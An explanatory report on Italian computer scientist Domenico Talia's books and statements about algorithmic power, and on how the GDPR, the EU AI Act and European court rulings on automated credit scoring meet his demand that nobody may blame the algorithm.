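# Domenico Talia on AI governance, European rules and the control of algorithms

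## Who is Domenico Talia, and where has he set out his views?

Domenico Talia (born 1960) is an Italian computer scientist and a professor of computer engineering at the University of Calabria, in southern Italy. He researches very large-scale data processing. Since 2018 he has also written books for general readers about algorithms, the data they use and the power they confer. In 2023 he signed a public call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems and a public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. His views on what the law should do about algorithms are spread across his books and a handful of articles and interviews, most of these in Italian.

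### Career and research

Talia works at DIMES, one of the university's engineering departments, and leads its laboratory SCALab. His university web page, *Domenico Talia*, also lists an honorary professorship at Amity University in India, an adjunct post at Fuzhou University in China and a partnership in the start-up DtoK Lab.

*Domenico Talia*, a profile for the 2025 edition of the European computing conference Euro-Par, lists Talia's research fields as parallel computing (splitting one large job among many processors that work at the same time), big-data analysis, high-performance and cloud computing, and distributed machine learning, in which many machines share the work of training one system. Euro-Par credits him with ten books and more than 400 papers. It also notes that he sits on the editorial boards of *IEEE Computer* and *ACM Computing Surveys* and has reviewed research for the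 European Commission and Italian public bodies.

At the time of an older, undated CRC Press profile, *Domenico Talia*, he had published five books and some 300 papers and directed ICAR-CNR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council. His interests then included data mining (the search for patterns in large stores of records), peer-to-peer systems and grid computing, which lets computers at separate institutions work as one. SCALab still lists a volume from those years, *Knowledge and Data Management in Grids* (2007), which he produced with Angelos Bilas and Marios Dikaiakos. By 2025 his research teams were also working on generative AI, with frameworks for health and for detecting misinformation.

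Talia has spent at least two decades working on the tools that make mass data analysis possible, and he knows at first hand what such systems can do. He writes about law as an informed citizen, since none of these posts or fields is legal. He is also part of the industry he criticises. Mazzotti (2023), in *Il futuro, l'intelligenza delle macchine e l'Impero degli Algoritmi*, a review of Talia's third popular book, describes him as a founder of start-ups and a technology consultant.

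He also writes literature. In a May 2023 notice in the regional daily *Quotidiano del Sud*, *Le ombre di Talia e le memorie dell'infanzia*, Veltri mentions collections of short stories, a travel book and a memoir, *Inventario delle ombre* ("Inventory of shadows"). The memoir is about a small Calabrian village in the 1960s and 1970s. Talia comes from such a village, Sant'Agata del Bianco.

### The basic terms

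Chapter 2 of Talia's 2019 book *Big Data and the Computable Society* (Perlego e-book edition) opens by defining an algorithm as an "ordered sequence of operations" that produces a result in a finite time. His everyday example is making fire in prehistoric times, which La Ragione's newspaper review *L'impero dell'algoritmo* (2021) retells. People had to carry out a series of actions to get heat, then a flame, and then to feed the flame and keep it alive. That series was an algorithm, though nobody wrote it down. The word "algorithm" comes from the Latin form of the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century Persian mathematician.

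Suppose that many thousands of households own stoves with sensors, and that each stove records the kind of wood, how damp it was, the draught, the hour and whether the flame held. Together, these records are *big data*, a very large collection, much of it about people's behaviour, that software searches for patterns. An analyst could use them to learn a good deal about when people are at home, as well as something about wood.

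Suppose an engineer wants the stove to predict whether a fire will catch. The engineer could write the rule by hand, or use *machine learning* and give a program the records. The program makes a guess for each record, compares it with what happened, and adjusts a set of internal numbers to make the next guess slightly more accurate. After many rounds, those numbers serve as a rule that nobody wrote and that people may be unable to read. According to Mazzotti, Talia's third book includes a remark by the researcher Kevin Slavin that we are now writing algorithms we cannot read.

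A *large language model* applies the method to text. The program learns from an enormous quantity of writing, including manuals on lighting fires, to predict which fragment of a word comes next. When someone asks it how to light damp logs, it builds the answer by predicting one fragment after another. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on models of this kind that have been further trained to follow instructions.

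Talia illustrates what pattern-finding software can do with an experiment by Julia Mossbridge, a psychologist at Northwestern University in Illinois, and her team. As he describes it in the Perlego extract, 28 volunteers read words one at a time while electrodes recorded their brain waves. The words came from the first chapter of Émile Zola's novel *Doctor Pascal*, sometimes in their proper order and sometimes shuffled. From the signals alone, an algorithm could determine with 90% accuracy whether a person had understood the text. Talia concludes that the programmers had put their intelligence into a system that became, for this one task, "more intelligent than themselves". The experiment as he describes it supports a narrower conclusion, because it only compares ordinary prose with scrambled words. It does not show that an algorithm can identify a reader who follows every sentence but misses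 the point.

Two European laws are relevant to what Talia asks of governments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. It gives those people rights over their data, including the right to see it and, in some circumstances, to have it deleted. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for those who make or use AI systems according to how risky the use is. It bans a few practices outright and places heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The GDPR began to apply in the year Talia's first popular book on the subject came out, and all four of his books appeared before the EU adopted the AI Act.

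### Four books, from personal data to thinking machines

The first, *La società calcolabile e i big data* ("The computable society and big data"), was published in 2018 by Rubbettino, a Calabrian publisher. It is about the digital world since the invention of the electronic computer and how that world has changed the way people live, act and even think. The blurb compares everyone to climbers short of breath on a digital mountain, trying to understand and master it. Mazzotti calls the book a popular essay, which fits the blurb, since it is written for anyone whose life the technology touches and assumes no training.

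World Scientific published the English version, *Big Data and the Computable Society*, a year later for a different readership. The publisher recommends it to scholars in computer science, anthropology, social studies and digital democracy. Talia (2019) covers subjects including citizens' privacy, the exercise of democracy, labour, social media and open data, and each chapter presents a set of questions and answers. The book has 29 short chapters in 184 pages. Many of the chapter titles concern personal information and its price: "Beware of that Data!", "The Money with Which We Pay the Web", "Data Brokers Know Us Without Being Our Friends" and "Who is the Owner of Facebook Data?"

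Chapter 1 discusses the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's account of why online protest flares up and dies away, and also draws on Carl Schmitt, Marx and Newton's definition of mass. Talia accepts most of Han's account but says that people online are weakly connected to one another rather than truly isolated. The chapter contains no measurements. Talia's popular writing is closer to the cultural essay than to his research papers, and most of its claims about society rest on argument and example.

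*L'impero dell'algoritmo* ("The empire of the algorithm") (Talia, 2021), also published by Rubbettino, is a 218-page book whose subtitle refers to "the intelligence of machines" and the form of the future. It begins with fire, moves through al-Khwarizmi to the middle of the twentieth century, when algorithms became instructions for electronic computers, and then covers their place in ordinary life today. La Ragione recommends it to people who keep hearing algorithms praised or cursed but do not know what they are, and says readers don't need to be mathematicians to follow it. One philosophical puzzle in the later pages is how algorithms can change the physical world so deeply when they are immaterial and manipulate only information, which is also immaterial.

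That last passage comes from Mazzotti's review, which quotes the book at some length and gives page numbers. The review mixes Talia's sentences with opinions about Russia, China and the United States that may be entirely Mazzotti's, and only the quotation marks separate the two. Mazzotti also cites page 32 for the claim that the German mathematician David Hilbert said no mechanical method can always decide whether a mathematical statement is true. Hilbert had hoped there was such a method, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is none. The error could be Mazzotti's or the book's, but it is a reason to rely on his review for little beyond the quotations.

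The fourth book, *From Algorithms to Thinking Machines: The New Digital Power*, is in English. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main learned society in computing, published the 308-page book on 25 September 2023. According to the abstract in the University of Calabria's records, Talia combines a layman's approach with a "well-founded scientific description". The book is therefore meant for readers without a technical education who are willing to learn how the systems work. It covers algorithms, data and machine learning first, then jobs, automatic decisions, social control and the political uses of algorithms by companies, governments and autocratic regimes. It also discusses value alignment (the problem of making an AI system act in keeping with what people value) and the ethics of programming.

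In 2018 and 2019 Talia worried mainly about what others know about a person and what they do with that knowledge. By 2023 he was also writing about how machines themselves behave and whose values a program carries. This was a change of emphasis, because the 2019 book already had chapters on machine learning and the future of work, and in its second chapter Talia already feared that algorithms might one day "take the upper hand" over humanity. He was also still writing about big data in 2023. The abstract of the 2023 book mentions neither ChatGPT nor language models, although ChatGPT had been public for ten months when the book came out, so it is uncertain how far the book deals with chatbots.

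### Articles, talks and interviews

His dated statements to the press about AI are from 2023. On 29 March, *la Repubblica* printed his reasons for signing the pause letter in an article by Arcangelo Rociola, *L'appello di Musk e mille esperti*. He told the news site TGCOM24 why he also signed the extinction statement. The technology site TecnoAndroid reproduces a long passage from that interview without giving its date, but the interview cannot be earlier than 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety published the statement.

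Two days after that statement, Talia also spoke about AI while presenting his childhood memoir at the university. He told the audience that reflection on memory has become fundamental in the face of AI, because machines tend to forget nothing. Researchers, he said, are even trying to make them forget the data they started from, which could prove "fatal" once reality has changed. Riera (2023) reported the remark the next day in *Così narro vite minute di gente comune*. It matches research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a system after training. In the first chapter of his 2019 book, Talia had already complained that hasty messages, which deserve to vanish like spoken words, stay in the memory of devices for years, except on Snapchat, which deletes them. Two later chapters are titled "Forgetting is More Difficult than Remembering" and "The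 Hypermnesia of the Network", hypermnesia being an abnormally strong memory.

Talia also wrote for the Italian technology news site Key4biz, which published his commentary on digital ideology in the age of AI on 27 June 2023 and, on 3 October, an article on whether algorithms will produce the journalism of the future.

No later popular book or press statement by Talia on AI has been found, but he may have produced others. In 2025 Euro-Par credited him with ten books in total without naming them.

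### What is open to read

None of the four books is freely available in full, and the access that readers have to each differs a good deal.

| Text | Date | What is openly available |
|---|---|---|
| *La società calcolabile e i big data* | 2018 | A bookseller's summary |
| *Big Data and the Computable Society* | 2019 | Chapter 1 complete, the opening of chapter 2 and the list of contents, at Perlego |
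| *L'impero dell'algoritmo* | 2021 | Quotations in the reviews by La Ragione and Mazzotti; the e-book is for sale |
| *From Algorithms to Thinking Machines* | 2023 | An abstract |
| Interview with *la Repubblica* | March 2023 | The whole article by Rociola, in a copy on a university course site |
| Interview with TGCOM24 | 2023 | One long quotation at TecnoAndroid |
| Two articles for Key4biz | June and October 2023 | Titles and dates in the listing at Key4biz |

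Talia's extended writing on algorithms is thus easiest to consult in its 2019 version, which predates the AI Act and ChatGPT. For 2021, the evidence is sentences that reviewers selected. Rubbettino hosts both reviews on its shop's website, and a publisher has little reason to display a hostile review there. For 2023, the fullest evidence is the answers, a few lines each, that he gave journalists within days of signing an appeal.

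## Who controls algorithms, in Talia's account, and who should?

Talia says that a few very large technology companies control algorithms, with governments as a second and less visible group. He is vaguer about who should control them. He wants far more people to understand algorithms and put them to civic use, but in his openly available texts he does not say who would then hold the power that the companies hold now.

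### From the trade in data to a ruling elite

*L'impero dell'algoritmo* contains Talia's most direct account of control. In a passage on page 8 that Mazzotti quotes, Talia writes that numbers have always surrounded human life, and that algorithms and computers have made them "vital" by turning them into material for automatic procedures that help and guide people.

By page 11, Talia argues that the world rests more and more on buying and selling data, and that this trade takes in every aspect of people's lives. His 2019 book gives the example of the supermarket loyalty card. The shop records each product a customer buys, with the price, time and branch, and uses this record to decide which vouchers to send. It may even learn things about customers that they do not know themselves.

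Only the few "giants" of computing know what is traded in this market and what it is really worth. Someone who uses a free map or email service doesn't see the profile that the company compiles or the price an advertiser pays to reach people who fit it. Firms that most people have never heard of hold such profiles too. Talia's 2019 book cites Acxiom, an American data broker (a firm that collects and sells personal information), which said it had about 1,500 pieces of information on each of nearly 800 million people.

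*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) divides people more finely, into those who generate data, those who can store them and those who know how to draw value from them. The last group sets the rules for everyone else. Talia's giants both store data and exploit them. A hospital or a tax office may store a great deal of data without the skill to exploit them, so possession alone does not bring much power, and Talia has good reason to stress knowledge.

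Talia claims that a "new technological elite" has power over people's lives, which goes beyond knowing what data are worth. Mazzotti quotes him calling this elite the new *razza padrona* ("ruling breed") of the lives of billions of people. The quotation has no page number, so it is weaker evidence than the passage on page 11.

In the second chapter of his 2019 book, extracted at Perlego, Talia traces the "enormous wealth and power" of Google, Amazon and Facebook to their algorithms and the data in their data centres. Google's algorithm selects the web pages that billions of people find, and Facebook's ranks the news from their contacts by importance. The companies can therefore influence what people see, as well as profit from what people reveal. The whole argument depends on how strongly this influence changes what people do, which Talia does not measure in these passages. In 2023 he added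 that the large companies answer only to Wall Street.

In Talia's view, people stand to lose more than money. Page 187 has a passage from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, for whom freedom means choosing as one wishes, without being coerced or swallowed up by some immense system, and includes the right to resist and to be unpopular. Another quotation, from page 211, refers to a push for "total automatism" and for the victory of computational thinking over emotion and conscience. But Mazzotti opens the quotation marks only after the subject of that sentence, so it is he who blames "our current public conduct". His remarks about American, Russian and Chinese technology are also outside the quotation marks.

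### Why online protest does not check this power

Talia doubts that the billions of people who supply the data can object together effectively, though in principle the internet gives them the means to do it. He explains why in the first chapter of the 2019 book, a response to Byung-Chul Han's essay *In the Swarm*. Han's "digital swarm" is a community of anonymous people who only seem to share thoughts and actions.

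The hopeful view of the internet rests on the fact that anyone online can reply publicly to a minister or a company, which television viewers cannot do. Talia grants that digital communication is "potentially symmetrical" but denies that it is symmetrical in practice. Powerful people keep their power when conversation becomes informal and fast, and they carefully use the same channels to spread their own message.

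Talia also argues that protest over those channels makes people feel they have acted, but the outrage subsides and the decisions and rules stay the same. Carl Schmitt, the German legal theorist, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, and Han jokes that the sovereign is now whoever commands the storms of outrage on the net. Talia calls this an "apparent sovereignty that gratifies but does not solve" and compares it to a placebo. Online protest may even do harm, because it spreads so quickly that marches and meetings seem obsolete, although their fixed places and times helped the older movements persist.

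Talia also thinks the online crowd lacks a common interest. It cuts across social classes, so it cannot take up the demands of any one class, and he concludes that it cannot become a "counter-power". Here he sides with Han against Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who in *Empire* put their hopes in the "multitude" as a force against capitalism. He adds that most members of the crowd only pass on what others have produced, much of it false, without checking it.

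In his one correction to Han, Talia thinks internet users are "weakly connected" rather than isolated. This matters for any remedy because users would then have ties to strengthen, instead of having to build a movement from nothing. Talia therefore calls for "more continuous and stable" communication, which he says sometimes produces lasting effects in the outside world.

He names no occasion on which it did, nor any protest that failed. The chapter is about protest against financial and political power in general, so applying it to the companies of *L'impero dell'algoritmo* extends his argument. His second chapter gives a reason to do so. If Facebook's algorithm determines which posts matter most, a campaign against Facebook on Facebook depends on the company for its audience. This is a stronger objection to online protest than anything in the first chapter, because it would apply even to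 a patient and well-organised crowd.

### Knowledge, civic use and open data

Talia's remedy in the 2021 book is to "imagine a civic and ethical use of the new technologies". Mazzotti quotes the phrase without a page number and adds, in his own words, that this requires spreading knowledge. The reviewer for La Ragione similarly concluded that people should understand algorithms so that they can use them without being used by them. Neither reviewer describes a particular civic use.

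Talia (2024) gives more practical detail in *Cloud Computing e Open Data*, slides on the Calabria region's website for a course on technology for public administration. He defines open data as digital information that anyone may use, reuse and redistribute free of charge, in a format that other programs can read and edit. He calls it a "common information heritage" from which people can make new applications, services and knowledge. He says public bodies must publish their data in this way, keep them accurate and maintain catalogues so that others can find them. EU rules identify six kinds of high-value data: maps and other geospatial data, earth observation and the environment, weather, statistics, companies and their ownership, and mobility.

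If a town publishes its bus movements, for example, a resident can check whether buses on the outskirts run less often than the council says, and a student can build a better timetable. The records on company ownership could help a journalist find out who really owns a firm. These civic uses need no permission from a technology company.

Open data of this kind does little about the market on page 11, though, because the duty to publish falls on public bodies and the profiles that Talia worries about belong to private firms. Anyone may reuse what the public bodies release, including the largest companies, which have the most computing power and analysts. The slides mainly explain existing Italian and European rules, so they show more about what Talia teaches officials than about what he would change.

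The second subject of the slides is cloud computing, in which an organisation rents storage and processing over the internet instead of owning the machines. Talia lists its advantages at length but warns that it leaves the provider responsible for the data and in control of them. Customers cannot install what they like, and a fault in one large system can affect thousands of them. He advises public bodies to be wary of standard contracts drafted by the provider alone and to write their own requirements into the agreement. He also recommends "open" systems that can exchange files with one another, to prevent lock-in, where a customer needs the storage provider's products to read its own data properly.

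His 2019 book has chapters on open data, public innovation and the ownership of Facebook data, but only their opening lines are free to read. The chapter on innovation begins with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, whose book *The Entrepreneurial State* argues that governments and public money have driven the development of new technologies. Talia calls the contributions on this theme significant, which suggests sympathy for an active state. The open-data chapter begins by noting that nobody can read the mass of digital records without software. The Facebook chapter opens with Mark Zuckerberg having to apologise to some two billion users. These opening lines contain no proposals, and it is unclear from them whether Talia thinks users should own their data.

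### Would public control be better?

Talia's account gives reason to set conditions on giving the state more power over algorithms, even if private companies have too much. According to Mazzotti's review, the controllers in *L'impero dell'algoritmo* include secret state-run organisations as well as the big digital entrepreneurs. This is Mazzotti's paraphrase, but Talia's other books are consistent with it. In 2019 he named financial power and political power as the "real powers" that online protest fails to move, and the abstract of his 2023 book again puts governments beside corporations.

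A government that took over the companies' data would know what they know about citizens and would also control the police. Open data, which Talia supports, partly addresses this problem because it makes the state disclose information to citizens instead of collecting more about them. It works for bus timetables and company registers, but it would do much less about secret agencies, which have the strongest reasons not to publish.

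European governments are more customers of the companies than rivals to them. Juan Carlos De Martin, a professor of computer engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, told Mingori (2025) that they have spent thirty years giving up control of digital infrastructure and now depend on large American firms, any of which could in theory switch off services that a country needs. This is an opinion given in an interview, but it agrees with Talia's warning to officials about the cloud. Gruppo 2003's *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech* (2026), a dossier by Italian scientists, puts the combined market value of NVIDIA, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $22.1 trillion. It links this wealth to control of computing power, privileged access to chips and data centres, the ability to attract talent and influence over what researchers study. Market value is only a rough guide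 to who develops AI, since it also reflects sales of telephones and advertising, and OpenAI is not among the six. But the concentration of knowledge that Talia described in 2021 now plainly extends to machines and people. Gruppo 2003 devotes part of the dossier to a European institution for AI and advanced computing. Such a body could give public researchers capacity of their own, but citizens would still need some way to check what governments did with it.

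### How would better-informed citizens act?

Talia's doubts about the online crowd are in tension with his faith in spreading knowledge. He complains that people online discuss everything without "sufficient knowledge", and education could help with that. But he also faults the crowd for lacking lasting ties, a common interest and a place to meet, which education would not by itself provide. A woman who has read all four of his books, for example, knows that her data are valuable but still cannot bargain with Google over the price.

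In the first chapter of the 2019 book, Talia offers one answer besides steadier organisation. He distinguishes the multitude who repeat things from a much smaller group who produce original information, opinion and analysis, and he expects the smaller group to play a "progressive and advanced role". He might have in mind independent journalists or researchers, but he does not say. *Datificazione e Cittadinanza* (Gaspani and Stefanizzi, 2026), an Italian volume on digital government, gives the idea some support. Its contributors find that the quality of the state's digital transformation depends on citizens' ability to understand, use and protect information about themselves, but also on data policy, how institutions work and intermediaries. Few residents will open a file of bus movements, for example, and most will need somebody to turn it into a map or a news story. But Talia's remedy for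 the power of one small, knowledgeable group relies on another such group, and he does not explain how the second would restrain the first.

A case from outside Talia's books suggests that users also need legal means to act on what they know. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that had permitted such transfers. Schrems knew more about the trade in data than most users did, but his knowledge would have changed little without a legal right, a regulator to complain to and a court that could overrule a powerful company.

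Rinaldi (2025) proposes another route, a "social AI" that its users would own democratically, in *Se è diseguaglianza non è intelligente*, an extract from a book by Talia's Italian publisher. Citizens would pool their data in networks of trust and manage them as a commons. He argues that data are better suited than oil to being managed this way, because any number of people can use them repeatedly without using them up. He says that projects in Italy have already analysed social data to predict and combat poverty, and he sees further uses in preventive health care and sharing renewable energy, but he gives no results.

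Rinaldi adapts a saying of Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, that people must first understand a social phenomenon, then agitate, and finally organise. Of the three, Talia has written most about understanding, and he thinks online agitation fades. Rinaldi has more to offer on organisation, because people who own a data pool together share an interest and have a reason to stay in touch after their anger has passed. But his plan has a large gap, because the data must first leave the companies' servers. He looks to European law for that, and complains that its promises have not yet been put into practice.

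## What does Talia ask of the law, and do the GDPR and the AI Act provide it?

Talia's main demand is that people answer for what software does to others. In "Accountable Men and Algorithms", Chapter 2 of his 2019 book (Perlego shows only the opening for free), he argues for protecting people from the "improper and irresponsible use" of software, so that nobody can justify a harm by saying "It is the fault of the algorithm". European law meets a good part of this demand, mostly through the GDPR. The AI Act would add to this protection, but its duties for software that judges people do not apply until December 2027.

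### Nobody may blame the algorithm

Talia refuses to conclude that nobody is responsible when a program wrongly rejects someone, even though nobody decided to reject that particular person. One person chose the data, another trained the model, a company sold it and a clerk passed on the result. He does not say in these pages which of them should be held responsible, and the courts have since had to work on that question.

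He also wants to limit what software decides. He writes that people must not let sequences of instructions determine "what is right for us or even what we ourselves are". This goes further than accountability, since it would rule out some automated judgements even if they were accurate and a company took responsibility for them.

His example is the brain-signal experiment with 28 volunteers, which he presents as a way to expose people who only claim to have understood a text. A school might use the software on a pupil who insists that she understood everything. If the reported 90% accuracy held in classrooms, the software would misjudge about one pupil in ten, and under Talia's principle the school could not dismiss those cases. The pupil could take an ordinary comprehension test, as the volunteers did, to show that the software was wrong. A person refused a bank loan has no similar remedy,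 because she cannot show that she would have repaid money she never received.

Talia relies on Stefano Rodotà, a jurist and the first president of Italy's data protection authority, who warned of a "dictatorship of the algorithm". In the passage Talia quotes, Rodotà says that a European directive and many national laws give everyone the right to know the logic of automated data processing, and forbid decisions based only on an automated evaluation of someone's personality. Rodotà infers that using an algorithm must not become a way to avoid responsibility. (The English edition has "de-contributing", probably a mistranslation of *deresponsabilizzazione*.) Talia makes the same point more plainly in his line about the fault of the algorithm.

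The directive dates from 1995, and the GDPR had already replaced it by the time the English edition came out. The argument still applies because the GDPR kept both rules.

### Where Talia stands on the two laws

Talia gives no opinion on the GDPR or the AI Act by name in his openly available writings and interviews. The comparison between his principle and the two laws is therefore this report's, and he might judge the laws differently.

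He did, however, sign an open letter about the AI Act while the EU was still negotiating it. The *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, dated 26 November 2023, lists him and his university among its hundreds of signatories, who were Italian AI researchers and a few foreign colleagues. That month the French, German and Italian governments had argued for letting the makers of large general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The signatories asked the Italian government to work for clear, binding rules instead.

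The signatories wanted the company that makes an AI model to carry part of the responsibility for tools built on it. Suppose a small firm in Calabria builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. If the law puts duties only on the finished tool, the firm must guarantee that it is reliable and transparent, although the firm controls neither the model nor the data behind it. Voluntary codes would not shift responsibility to the model's maker, the signatories wrote, because nobody can impose a penalty for breaking them.

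This is more specific than anything in the opening of chapter 2. Talia signed a text that others may have written, so it is evidence of what he supported but not of how he would have phrased it. The signatories largely got what they asked for. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated by Parliament's researchers in October 2026, the negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the European Commission's original proposal. Since August 2025, makers of these models have had to document them, inform the firms that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce wider risks.

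Talia (2026) returns to the trade in personal data in *Privacy Merchants and Data Protection in the Age of Big Data*. He argues that privacy must be a "primary goal" in designing digital systems and that people need techniques to limit access to personal data and their sale. He accepts that public services need data too and wants a balance. The abstract mentions a proposal for protecting personal data but doesn't give its terms. The GDPR regulates this trade but does not forbid it. A data broker needs a legal ground, but this may be its own "legitimate interests" if the person's interests do not outweigh them, so a real limit on sales would go further than the GDPR does.

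### From Rodotà's directive to the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR now includes the right to know the logic. It lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If software alone makes a significant decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cesaro (2024), in *Il complesso rapporto tra automatismo digitale e protezione dei dati personali*, calls this the principle of non-exclusivity, under which a machine may contribute to a decision but may not make it alone.

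Under Article 22's three exceptions, a decision may be fully automated if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person still has the right to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

Italian judges applied similar ideas to the state in a dispute over school posts. The education ministry had used software to assign newly hired teachers, and some ended up in distant provinces without learning why. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled that the authorities must be able to explain the rule such software applies and that judges must be able to review it. In a 2020 judgment it added that a human must be able to check, confirm or overturn the software's decision. Under these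 rulings, an official could not defend an assignment by pointing to the algorithm, which is very close to what Talia asks.

### A bank refuses a loan

Suppose a nurse in Cosenza applies online for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. The bank buys her score from a credit agency, which gives her 580 points. The bank's software rejects anyone below 620, so it refuses her within a minute.

Talia's principle requires a person or company to take responsibility for refusing the loan and to be ready to defend that decision. Saying that the computer turned the applicant down is not a defence. The principle does not entitle her to the money, as the bank may have good reason to doubt that she can repay.

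Under the GDPR, the nurse can ask the bank and the agency what data they hold on her, and each normally has a month to answer. She may find that the agency has recorded against her an unpaid telephone bill belonging to another woman of the same name, and she can make it correct the record. Such a correction is often the most useful thing the law offers, and she does not need to understand the software to get it.

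Next she can ask for a human review. The bank might try to avoid this by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, so that it can claim the software no longer decides alone. Europe's data protection authorities have rejected this in joint guidelines, which say the employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must actually consider the case.

The agency has a better excuse, because it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

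The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 on the ground that it did not decide, while the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Rodotà had described the old directive in the same way.

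Under this ruling, the nurse can hold the agency to account as well as the bank. But how strongly a lender must rely on a score is still open to argument. If the bank's officers regularly lend to people with 580 points after reading their payslips, the agency can say that its score did not determine the bank's decisions.

The law falls furthest short of Talia's demand on compensation. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a company that has broken the rules and caused damage escapes liability only by proving that it was "not in any way" responsible for the event. This nearly bans companies from blaming the algorithm. But the nurse must first prove a breach, a loss and the link between them. If the agency handled accurate data lawfully and the model's assessment of her was wrong, she may get nothing. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove such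 links in court cases about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The AI Act allows people to complain to an authority but creates no right to damages.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act classes software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from tools for detecting financial fraud. Article 14 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. A bank that uses the system must assign this supervision to someone with the training and authority to overrule the system. The bank must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and tell applicants that it uses such a system.

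A supervisor with two hundred files to clear in a day may still agree with the score every time. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this risk by requiring that supervisors be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but that is a weak safeguard against a heavy workload. A slide on Article 14 from the Intesa Sanpaolo Innovation Center, part of an Italian banking group, is headed, roughly, "human in the loop… well… yes, but…".

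The Act also includes Article 86, which entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions that significantly affect the person and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human being made with the software's help. If a loan officer weighed the nurse's score against her payslips and then refused her, Article 86 would be more useful to her than Article 22. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

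Most of this is not yet in force for the nurse. High-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), after Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), the European body for the leasing industry.

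Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties, and under the Act's original timetable it was to apply from August 2026. But a bank could argue that the right has no effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply. The nurse would be unwise to depend on it before December 2027.

Other parts of the Act do apply in December 2026. The bans on the most harmful practices, such as manipulating people or scoring their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, have applied since February 2025. National authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are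 dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, a duty that lawmakers did not defer (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). None of these rules helps someone with an ordinary credit score based on her financial records.

Parliament justified the delay by saying that technical standards and other support for companies were not ready. A bank cannot easily prove that human oversight is adequate when nobody has agreed how to measure it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and that the EU postponed them instead of fixing them. Someone who shares Talia's concerns would object instead that the delay lets banks use scoring software for sixteen more months without meeting the Act's standards for oversight.

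Iannuzzi (2025), in *L'AI Act nell'ecosistema normativo europeo in tema di digitale*, stresses that the AI Act is by no means an isolated measure among the EU's digital laws, and the nurse's case supports this. National rules under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under them, an applicant can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review when a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if software did not decide alone. If Italy has its rules in place, they give the nurse much of what Article 86 would.

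The GDPR may change in the other direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make the bank's position easier. As of 1 July 2026, the proposal still had to pass through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

### Can anyone explain a learned model?

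All these rights to an explanation may be technically impossible to satisfy in full. If the agency's model has learned from millions of past loans, the engineers could print every number in it and the nurse would still not understand its decision. The signatories of the November 2023 letter themselves listed the difficulty of explaining a model's answers among the defects of generative AI, and Talia said that year that even the makers do not know what their models can do. If that is right, no one can comply with a law that requires a full explanation.

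The objection is weaker for credit than for chatbots. Many lenders still use scorecards, which add or subtract a set number of points for each fact, such as a late payment or years in the same job. A clerk can explain a scorecard's result completely. A bank that chooses a less readable model because it predicts slightly better can be held responsible for that choice.

The Court of Justice addressed the harder cases in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found the customer's finances inadequate. The judges held that the customer had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation from the agency of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result.

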